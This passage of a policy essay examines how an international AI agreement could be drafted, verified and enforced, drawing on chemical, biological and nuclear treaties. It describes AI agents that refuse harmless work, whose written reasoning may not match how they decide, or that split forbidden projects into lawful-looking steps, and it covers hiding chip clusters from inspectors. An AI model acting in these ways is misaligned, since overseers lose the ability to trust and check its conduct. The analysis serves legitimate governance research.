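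Chlorine in the Syrian civil war is a less exotic example. It is a common industrial chemical, so Syria did not have to declare or destroy its ordinary stocks when it joined the Convention. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* discusses the later allegations of chlorine attacks in light of the "general-purpose criterion", the usual name for the test in Article II. Under this test, chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when it is loaded into a barrel bomb.

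### What the missing entries did cost

The gap in the schedules still mattered, because a state can more easily conceal a chemical that inspectors have no routine reason to ask about. The Arms Control Association's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) goes further and says that agents missing from the updated list technically escaped the duties to declare and destroy them. On a strict reading, though, the duty to destroy covers unlisted agents too, since the Convention requires states to destroy all their chemical weapons and Article II defines those by purpose.

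Closing the gap took more than two years. Members adopted the new entries in November 2019, about 20 months after the attack, and the entries took effect in June 2020. Canfil's account of the bargaining draws on Kelle (2022), *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed families of chemicals that would have included at least 300 billion possible molecules, many of them not very toxic. Russia wanted much narrower families, one version of which would have covered only seven molecules. The members compromised. About two months after the new entries took effect, a poisoner used an agent they did not cover.

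The novichok case supports Canfil's general theory better than it supports Canfil's account of the Convention. The purpose-based definition covered an unforeseen chemical immediately, while the lists did not include it in 2018 or a close relative in 2020. The definition and the lists are parts of the same long treaty, so the difference has little to do with the Convention's length.

The case also shows that a good definition can do little on its own. Western governments had a clear rule and strong evidence in 2018, but another poisoning followed within two and a half years.

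### Which AI changes resemble the novel satellite

Some advances in AI, such as a larger training run, a faster chip or a new arrangement of a model's layers, change the amounts or the details, but an inspector can still count the operations. A cap on training compute therefore applies to these advances as easily as the specific treaty text applied to an ordinary satellite with a repeating path.

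The novel satellite did not follow a regular path. Every earlier satellite had, so the drafters had never needed to say whether a regular path mattered. A rule about large training runs also relies on patterns that have mostly held so far.

| Source of the new capability | Example | What the rule takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| After training | A finished model solves much harder problems by working on each one for longer | Training settles what a model can do |
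| After training | A model writes notes and tools for itself and reuses them for months | A model learns only by changing its weights |
| After training | Hundreds of small models work as a team | One system contains one model |
| Without a large run | A small model learns from a large model's answers | A model's own training run includes all the computation behind it |
| Without a large run | A new algorithm needs a thousandth of the usual computation | A dangerous model needs a large run |

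Suppose a treaty forbids only "a training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP", and a company's model becomes far more capable by rewriting its own notes and tools. On an honest reading, the company has not broken this rule. Canfil's results suggest that most lawyers, including those working for a neutral body, would say so with some confidence. The case of a small model that learns from a large one is less clear, because its "training run" might include the large model's work.

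A rule on "any computation that changes the weights of a general-purpose AI model" is broader because it covers the efficient algorithm and the small model, whatever the size of the run. It still misses the model that keeps notes, since its weights stay the same. The word "weights" would limit this rule much as "planetary" limited the satellite treaty.

"Any process that makes a general-purpose AI system more capable" would cover all five examples, but it would also cover giving an office chatbot a calculator. For this problem, the Chemical Weapons Convention may be more useful to AI drafters than the Geneva Protocol. Its definition of a toxic chemical is broad enough to include household bleach, so it allows such chemicals for legitimate purposes, provided the types and quantities fit those purposes. An AI agreement could similarly cover every process that increases capability and then allow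 stated purposes at a scale that fits them. An accounting firm that lets its software keep notes on clients' invoices would pass this test. A company that used 50,000 chips to run a model that keeps improving its own research tools would have to justify much more.

Toxicologists can test whether a chemical kills, and they broadly agree about the result. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a gain in AI capability is dangerous, which is an important weakness in the comparison. Without such a test, the broad rule would depend heavily on its list of permitted purposes, and companies would argue about those instead.

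Drafters can look for hidden assumptions before they sign. For each important noun in the prohibition, they can ask engineers what all current systems have in common and whether the clause would still apply to a system that lacked it. They won't find every assumption, but a few afternoons with people who build models should be enough to find the ones in the table.

Some gaps will be deliberate. Canfil notes that the Soviet Union kept its novichok work secret during the negotiations. American officials had reportedly known about the possibility of novichoks since 1990, but did not raise it for fear of exposing their sources. Canfil also notes that in Cold War talks the United States pushed for wording that left out technologies where it expected an advantage. A state that expects to stay ahead may also prefer a text that becomes outdated, because its rivals then have to offer something in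 return for each update.

The government whose companies lead in AI will probably be the first to learn of a new way to gain capability without a large training run. If its negotiators ask to replace "any process" with "any training run", they may just want a rule that is easier to check, but the other side should find out what those companies have been working on before it agrees.

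## Making compliance checkable and breaches provable

A government can reasonably ask for wording it can check, even if it has other motives too. Enforcement takes four steps: the parties declare what they have, inspectors compare the declarations with what they find, somebody decides whether a discrepancy is a breach, and the other parties respond. Each step needs its own wording, and the draft by Scher and colleagues includes some for all four.

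| Step | What the text has to settle | What the draft provides |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring | The object, the unit and the deadline | A register of every cluster above 16 H100s or the equivalent within 120 days, with locations and quantities, updated every 90 days |
| Inspecting | Who can enter, where and how soon | Continuous monitoring of declared sites, and access to a suspected site within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in any one country |
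| Finding a breach | Who decides, and how quickly | The accused party acknowledges a complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within 5 days, and an Executive Council can then decide |
| Responding | Which measures are available | Extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions and, in the last resort, "protective actions" |

Finding a breach is the weakest step in the draft. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. If American satellites spotted a suspicious building in Sichuan, China could block the inspection and later block any finding against itself. The draft gives both countries all the technical body's data so that they can reach their own conclusions, but this doesn't give inspectors access to the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better default, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless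 three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

### Counting objects and proving bad faith

Inspectors need something to count and a procedure that both sides accepted before any dispute began. The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, so a Huawei chip counts according to its speed. It also counts a broken chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, because otherwise an operator could report a thousand working chips as broken and move them to another building.

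Inspectors can't tell from a chip count why someone arranged the chips the way they did. Suppose a company rents a hundred garages and puts 16 H100s in each, the most that the draft allows outside monitored sites. Inspectors who visit any one garage would find nothing wrong. But the 1,600 chips together, running at half speed, could perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks, although slow connections between the garages would probably make it take longer.

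The draft forbids parties to split up chips "to evade this requirement". Spreading chips across garages is therefore a breach if the accuser can show that the company did it to evade the requirement, or that the chips were working together. The company will say it chose garages because they are cheap. The accuser can answer this more easily if the agreement states the purpose of the chip limit, such as preventing anyone from training a large model unobserved, because everyone can then ask whether the arrangement makes sense for any reason other than defeating that purpose.

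### Evidence from three treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 15 articles and does not provide for inspectors. Its ban depends on purpose. A party may not make or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

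The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the matter the following year. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak, which Finke cites as an instance of a party admitting that it had violated the convention.

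Other governments lacked the facts to prove a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's broad wording did not prevent them from proving one, since making anthrax for weapons is a breach on any reading. Governments still lack such proof in current disputes. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, and Russia accuses the United States over laboratories in Ukraine.

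START and its protocols ran to hundreds of pages. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads so that counting missiles gave an agreed count of warheads. As Scher and colleagues describe, the parties exchanged diagrams of their sites and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. They also shared almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment needed to read it. New START followed in 2010, with a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year.

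The United States and Russia paused inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing inspections and a meeting of the treaty's commission. Russia suspended its participation the next month, alleging American non-compliance, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

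Detailed rules did not keep Russia in the treaty, but they made one kind of breach very easy to prove. The United States could show without secret intelligence that its inspectors had not been allowed in. Once inspections had stopped, it was harder to tell whether Russia was complying with the warhead limit. Reporting on 2024, American officials could say only that Russia was probably close to the limit and might have exceeded it slightly at times.

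The Non-Proliferation Treaty has only 11 articles. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection, and each state's safeguards agreement with the IAEA specifies what the state must report and how inspectors measure it. The agency now monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in 1992. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency soon found that their samples did not match the plutonium it had declared, and asked to see two sites where they suspected it had hidden waste. North Korea refused. In April 1993 the agency's board found it in breach of the agreement, without having to prove that anyone was building a bomb. The finding came 13 years before North Korea tested a bomb, but it did not stop the programme.

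During the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material, and states could adopt it without amending the treaty. In 2003 the agency established that Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years, but counting centrifuges can't settle whether the work's purpose was peaceful, as Iran has always insisted.

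These three treaties differed in too many other ways for us to conclude that long treaties that set numbers work better than short ones that state general purposes.

| | Biological weapons | START and New START | Non-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Short and general | Long and numerical | Short, with detail in separate agreements |
| Inspections | None | Frequent, by the rival | Regular, by an international agency |
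| Ease of counting | Very hard, since a small sample can grow into a stockpile | Fairly easy, since satellites can see silos, submarines and bombers | Moderate, since inspectors can weigh and sample nuclear material |
| Why governments signed | Many doubted that germs were useful in war, and the United States had already renounced them | Both had far more weapons than they needed | Most did not want their neighbours to have the bomb, and they gained access to civilian nuclear technology |

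The Soviet programme could have survived because the convention was short, because it had no inspectors, because laboratories are easy to disguise or because the Soviet government never meant to comply. Comparing three treaties isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Governments also tend to write detailed rules for things they already know how to inspect, so detailed rules may result from easy verification as much as they make verification easier. Still, detailed definitions would have made no difference at Sverdlovsk unless the convention had also given someone the right to enter the site.

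### What a chip register could prove

When a state submits its first register of AI chips, other parties will have no complete list to compare it with. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the total to particular buildings, but it looked only for large buildings.

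Satellites can find large data centres. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building. One program that searches satellite images for data centres found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

The table shows these findings on visibility alongside the time a hidden cluster would need to reach the lowest and highest caps in the published proposals. The times assume the chips run at half speed and work together perfectly.

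| Hidden cluster | What an outsider would see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container | 8 months | 640 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling units like those of a hotel or supermarket | 3 weeks | 64 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Unusual cooling plant, unless someone disguises it | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | A site that is difficult to hide | 6 hours | 8 months |

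A state could therefore break the lower cap in three weeks in a building that looks like a supermarket. Breaking the higher cap within a year would take more than 60,000 chips. Before choosing a cap, drafters should ask what size of cluster the parties can find. Even large clusters might escape detection, since *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a determined effort could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

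Drafters have good reason to write the duties around chips instead of data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers tracking chips more promising than looking for data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will let developers train one model across many sites. New chips are the easiest to track because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories produce all the main processors, although China is building its own supply chain.

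The agreement would have to impose duties that cover each chip from manufacture to destruction. MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice of any transfer and the technical body's approval before the chip moves. If tracking works, a hidden site can contain only chips made before the agreement. These usually have a useful life of a few years, so the problem of hidden chips should shrink over time.

### What inspectors could learn inside a data centre

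*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check the design of data centres, as the IAEA does for nuclear facilities. This could help ensure that a building has no hidden room for an undeclared cluster. The agreement would have to give inspectors the plans, preferably before construction starts, because a false wall is harder to find once it is built.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Training a large model requires chips to exchange a lot of data, while running a finished model requires much less. Scher describes dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 64 chips and restricting the connections between groups. The groups could still run existing models but would be very inefficient at training a large one together. This works only if distributed training doesn't improve too much, so the agreement should let the implementing body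 change the limit.

An operator would also declare the jobs its chips had run. Inspectors could rerun a sample of them on other machines and check whether the results match. This would catch false declarations but would not reveal undeclared jobs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method meant to let an operator prove to an auditor that its cluster ran nothing undeclared. It does not address which jobs an agreement should allow or whether the declared jobs comply.

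Drafters need to require operators to declare every computing job and keep enough data to repeat it, and they need to define which jobs are forbidden. They also have to decide what happens if the verification methods fail. Under MIRI's draft, if inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off and let them confirm that it stays off. This gives the operator a strong reason to help inspectors, whereas if doubtful jobs could continue, the operator would benefit from keeping inspectors unsure.

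### Capability and research

If all these measures worked, inspectors could report that a company's 50,000 chips had run only declared jobs and that no training run had exceeded the cap, but not that the resulting model was safe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that capability tests or checks on outputs must eventually supplement checks on training compute. An agreement that relies on capability tests therefore needs to grant a right of access to the model, separate from the right to count chips.

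A research ban is even harder to verify, and Scher calls its verification one of the weak points of the plan. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff. These measures might be feasible for that group, but not for the millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI, a few of whom might develop a different approach on ordinary computers.

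A finished model can also do research while an inspector sees only permitted use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but a drafter can't assume that will stay true.

The best option here is probably to add duties whose breach others can see, as they could when Russia and North Korea refused inspections. The draft requires parties to protect whistleblowers, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them and offers them asylum. It also copies older arms treaties' ban on deliberately hiding things from satellites and other remote monitoring. A government may be unable to prove that a secret project exists, but it can show that a rival refused to let inspectors interview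 three named researchers or built a roof over a set of cooling towers. The text should make such a refusal a breach in itself.

### When reputation is the main sanction

Finke deliberately assumes a pessimistic case in which no signatory can shut down another's AI development. In a more hopeful case, the signatories would jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure. If they can't shut each other down, great powers face only minor material consequences for cheating, and their main reason to comply is to protect their reputation. Finke adds that reputation matters more if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, though it is uncertain whether they will.

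Reputation works as a sanction only if governments outside the dispute believe the accusation and care about it. Clear rules mostly help by making accusations easier to believe. When the United States accused Russia of refusing New START inspections, other governments could judge the accusation without trusting American intelligence or interpreting a difficult phrase. In November 2022 Russia invoked the Biological Weapons Convention to ask the Security Council to investigate its claims about laboratories in Ukraine. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia's evidence was weak, which probably explains most of the abstentions, but the convention also gave those ten governments no inspection reports to consult.

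A clear purpose helps more with making others care about a breach than with proving it. If a hospital group exceeds a training cap by 5 percent, the breach is certain, but hardly anyone will want to punish it. If a company does the same at an undeclared site disguised as a cold store, the accuser can point to the agreement's purpose to explain why this is more than a paperwork offence. This effect may be limited, because among Canfil's lawyers, concern for reputation mostly reinforced whatever the wording already supported.

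On balance, clear rules seem more useful for making an accusation credible, as long as the accuser can publish the evidence. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors report to the Executive Council, and the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, but no one is required to inform the public or the other parties. An agreement that relied on reputation would need a sentence requiring the implementing body to publish every refusal and a summary of every finding, with the sensitive parts removed.

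### AI agents that refuse to breach a treaty

Governments will increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build these agents to follow instructions loyally but refuse any action that violates a chosen treaty. States could then rely less on intrusive inspections of how a rival uses its agents. This might help prevent automated AI research, which inspectors can hardly see, if the treaty prohibited agents from doing it.

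Before acting, an agent could go through these steps:

1. Look for possible conflicts between the treaty and its goal or plan.
2. Find the provisions that might apply and work out the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, consult other international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty names.
4. Compare the likelihood of a breach with an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty could set.
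5. Go ahead, or refuse and suggest an alternative.

Suppose a treaty forbids work that would "materially advance toward superintelligence", and a defence ministry asks an agent to make its training software run faster. Under the Vienna Convention's rules, the agent would read the phrase in light of the treaty's object and purpose. If only one of two readings lets the treaty have its proper effect, the agent should choose that one. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that listing constraints without explaining them encourages agents to look for loopholes, so an open-ended clause needs a clear statement of aims.

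Often, though, several readings would let the treaty work, and one of them suits the agent's own government. The proposal concedes that states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests. An American agent and a Chinese agent could then each follow the treaty as it understood it, while one sped up the software and the other refused to.

More detail would reduce this problem. Agents can read very long documents, so drafters could write separate obligations for a particular military base or undersea cable, and rules that apply only if a certain technology appears. This is a strong argument for an exhaustive text, because people wouldn't have to work through it all themselves. But negotiators would still have to agree on the detail, and they may lack the time or the political will. A longer text can also contain more contradictions. Alternatively, a tribunal of human experts could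 rule on real and hypothetical cases, and the agents would treat its rulings as precedents. States might object if those rulings drifted away from what they had agreed.

An agent's legal reasoning may also not be what it appears to be. When someone anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition in 2025, the judges gave them average to superior scores but found the substantive analysis weak. Legal skill will probably keep improving, but a harder problem is that a model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described the method for identifying customary law but did not follow it. The parties could respond by testing agents on many cases until they were satisfied with the answers, much as people assess human judges by their record.

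An open-ended text also leaves room for manipulation. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider how the parties have applied a treaty, and an AI agent might look for that evidence online. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A state could plant false records of treaty practice in the same way, unless the treaty limited agents to an authenticated archive.

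A team of agents could also divide a forbidden project into steps that each look lawful, as the company did with its garages. The proposal focuses on agents that states deploy, but private companies do most frontier development. A treaty would therefore have to require governments to impose the same design on companies through domestic law.

The hardest objection is that each government would need to know that its rival's agents were built this way and had not changed since. It could check that nobody had altered the approved models, or have the agents connect regularly to a certified server that audits their legal judgments. But a government that wanted to cheat could run ordinary agents in an undeclared data centre, and the other parties would again have to find the chips.

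## Exceptions, reservations and withdrawal

An AI agent that refuses to do anything a treaty prohibits will also refuse harmless work that the drafters forgot to allow. Suppose a national weather service wants to train a forecasting model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap in MIRI's draft. Nobody seriously expects a weather model to escape human control, but whether the service may train it depends on how the agreement handles exceptions.

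An exhaustive text lists its *carve-outs*, the activities it expressly permits that the prohibition would otherwise cover. If the list includes self-driving cars and medicine but not weather forecasting, a weather service's training run is illegal if the prohibition covers it. Lawyers will tend to read the omission as deliberate, since the drafters plainly considered exceptions and didn't include this one. The weather service has to wait for an amendment, while companies try to fit other work into the listed categories. For example, a developer could train a general-purpose model on the whole internet, add some medical journals and classify it as medical technology.

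Under an objectives-based text, a weather service can build a forecasting model without asking permission, because a ban on systems that "could escape human control" does not cover forecasting. But each government decides for itself how far this implied exception extends, and one that approves a weather model could use the same reasoning to approve a military planning system.

Drafters can reduce both problems, at some cost in time, by letting the implementing body grant exceptions case by case.

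### Granting exceptions by vote

An earlier version of MIRI's Article IV lets the Executive Council authorise carve-outs, by a two-thirds majority, for "activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and for other work done in a way the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP and can create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

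The weather service could apply because of the words "such as". Under the latest draft, which has a two-member council, the United States and China would both have to approve the application. On a council of 15, ten votes would be enough. Either way, governments could trade votes, with one supporting a rival's application for robot taxis in return for support for its own drug laboratory. The Director-General's safety judgment limits such deals, as long as the Director-General doesn't depend on the same governments for reappointment.

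Some of the three named activities are also much riskier to exempt than others. A company could describe almost any training as a safety evaluation, including training a dangerous model to find out how dangerous it is. "Medical technology" includes software that designs proteins, some of which might be toxic. A vote to exempt all of medicine would be nearly as risky as listing medicine in the treaty. It would be much safer to vote on exempting one hospital's model, for a stated amount of computation and with an expiry date.

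The Montreal Protocol has a similar system. Developed countries had to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005, except for uses that the parties accepted as critical. American growers of strawberries and tomatoes said they had no good substitute, and the American exemptions for 2005 came to more than a third of what the country had used in 1991. But the exemptions expired, so growers had to keep justifying them, and by 2016 they had shrunk to about 1 percent of 1991 use. The ozone layer could tolerate a decade of generous exemptions, which may be too dangerous for frontier AI, but setting expiry dates still seems worth copying.

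### Broad principles with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI contains written exemptions and leaves each state to apply them. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Its convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It will bind the states that ratify it, but it does not limit how capable a system may be.

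In the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, Article 3 sets out what the convention covers:

| Activity | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Public authorities, and companies acting for them | The convention applies |
| Other companies | Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and can change its declaration at any time |
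| National security | A party need not apply the convention, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions |
| Research and development before a system is available for use | Exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence | Outside the convention, with no conditions |

The European Commission (2025) links the exclusion of defence to the Council of Europe's statute. The national security exemption is more contentious. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a blanket exemption, but quotes it as covering "national interests", which is broader than the treaty's "national security interests".

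For *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a paper for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank, Hoxtell (2025) interviewed negotiators and observers and found that the two main exemptions came from opposite sides. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, would not accept binding rules for companies, largely because Congress had not passed any. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies unless a state opted out, but had to settle for requiring each state to declare what it would do about them.

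The two sides swapped positions on national security. American officials wanted the agreement to cover it, partly so that a country like China could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU members keep control of their own security.

Hoxtell concludes that the exemptions will probably make the convention less effective, because they leave gaps where AI poses some of the greatest threats to people's rights. The convention's defenders reply that general principles don't go out of date with the technology, and point to the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which is still in use more than two decades after it opened for signature. They also argue that flexibility attracts more countries. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the freedom to fit the measures to each country's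 legal system.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that the negotiators lowered the level of protection but denies that abstract wording weakens the duties. Stoyanova argues that existing human rights law helps to fill in the principles, which can also guide how courts develop that law. This is a good defence of general wording, since a general duty to respect privacy can be demanding. But it doesn't answer the complaint about exemptions, because an exempt intelligence agency has no duties under the convention.

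The argument about attracting countries looks weaker two years on. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May, so the convention was not in force. More ratifications may follow, since the process is often slow. But Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump. If it doesn't, the negotiators weakened the rules on companies to attract a country that won't join.

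The declarations already differ. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures" without saying what they are.

An agreement on frontier AI would not work with the same exemptions. The research exemption would leave out most training and much of the internal use before release. The national security exemption might leave out the rest, since almost any frontier model is useful to an army or an intelligence service. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles secrecy better. It applies fully to armies but lets a state cover sensitive equipment during inspections. Similarly, a defence ministry could let inspectors count its chips while keeping its models' purpose secret.

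### Reservations

A state can also write an exception for itself. A *reservation* is a statement that a state makes when it signs or ratifies a treaty, in order to exclude or change the legal effect of some provision for itself. (Finke uses the word more loosely, for any provision that allows changes to a treaty after it enters into force.)

Many parties to the Geneva Protocol, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. For them, the Protocol banned only the first use of chemical weapons, so their armies had a reason to keep stockpiles.

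Under the Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty rules it out or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A state could reserve an extra month to file its reports on AI training under this test, but it couldn't exempt its military data centres from a training cap, since it could then train anything it liked there. It's harder to say whether a state could accept the rest of the agreement but reserve a cap of 2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^24. A clear statement of purpose would help, but the other parties would have to decide for themselves if no court had jurisdiction.

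The default rules give those parties little leverage. A state that doesn't object within 12 months usually counts as having accepted the reservation. If it does object, the disputed provision normally doesn't apply between it and the reserving state to the extent of the reservation. This can work for an extradition treaty. But if China objected to an American reservation about the training cap, it would gain nothing if the cap applied less strictly between them.

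A stricter rule applies to treaties among a few states that agreed to be bound only if all of them applied the whole text. Every party must accept a reservation to such a treaty. An agreement between the leading AI powers would probably fall under this rule, but drafters can avoid a dispute over whether it does by forbidding reservations. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles and allows reservations to its annexes if they are compatible with its object and purpose.

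A country can get around a ban on reservations by writing an exception into its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans reservations to its articles, but in 1998 the US Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security interests, an exception the convention does not contain. An AI agreement should therefore require each party to submit its implementing laws for review before the agreement's limits take effect.

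An exhaustive text gives states more provisions to reserve against. In a two-sentence agreement, a reservation to the central prohibition would almost certainly defeat the agreement's purpose, but a state hardly needs one, because it can announce how it understands "could escape human control" and call this an interpretation.

### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

Withdrawal is the largest exception because it frees a state from every limit at once. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and describe the events. Finke gives the notice period as six months, but that is the notice period in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

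This wording is so general and vague that it could cover a war, an invention or a change of government in a neighbouring country. The words "if it decides" also leave the judgment to the state that wants to withdraw.

North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, soon after the IAEA had asked to see two suspected waste sites. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. The United States and many other parties have never recognised the withdrawal, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

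The United States followed the procedure more carefully when it left the ABM Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice, saying that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and hostile states. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but did not dispute the right to leave. The day after it took effect, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, another nuclear treaty.

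Iran may be the next country to withdraw from the NPT. In Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, the lawmakers invoked the extraordinary-events clause, citing attacks on Iran's nuclear sites and the killing of its scientists. They also alleged that inspections had been a cover for espionage and said that "maximum supervision has brought not the slightest security". Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported that Iran was still a party in early October, and its foreign ministry promised to meet its obligations for as long as it remained one. In TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*, from November, a member of parliament argued that the attacks had already ended Iran's membership and that it need not announce a withdrawal. The treaty does not support that reading, because it requires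 notice.

The Iranian complaint applies to AI as well. A register of data centres with their locations, like the one in MIRI's draft, could also be used as a list of targets. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. An AI agreement could include a similar promise for declared sites that comply with the limits.

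Finke compares the exit clauses of several treaties:

| Treaty | Reason required | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | None, after about 14 years | 2 years | Japan |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | None, after 3 years | 1 year | United States, twice |
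| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Extraordinary events | 12 months, or until the end of any armed conflict the state is in | Nobody |

The requirement to give a reason doesn't seem to have deterred any state from withdrawing, though there are too few cases to be sure. Drafters could make the requirement stricter by listing the events that justify withdrawal, such as a training run above the cap in a country outside the agreement, or a confirmed breach by another party. Other governments could then recognise a pretext more easily. But a state with a serious grievance that isn't on the list might cheat instead of leaving.

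The rules that apply after a state gives notice of withdrawal matter at least as much as its reason for leaving. Inspectors usually lose their rights when a state leaves. UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture* reports that Russia's exit on 1 November 2026 ended the mandate of the committee that monitored its prisons. Under the general law of treaties, a state that withdraws is still responsible for earlier breaches, but unless the agreement says otherwise, it keeps the chips and research staff it gathered while it was a party. An AI agreement could keep inspectors in place throughout the notice period and keep certain chips under seal afterwards.

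### When the text does not mention withdrawal

The two-sentence AI article doesn't mention withdrawal, so the Convention on the Law of Treaties would supply the rules. Under Article 54, a party can withdraw as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the other parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 lets a party withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and the party must give at least 12 months' notice.

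In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN's legal office replied that North Korea could withdraw only if every other party agreed. North Korea stayed, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report on its compliance. This outcome was more orderly than the one under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea gave up very little by staying in a human rights treaty without inspectors.

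A state could also invoke Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. It would have to show that the parties had not foreseen the change, that the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change had radically transformed their remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties have.

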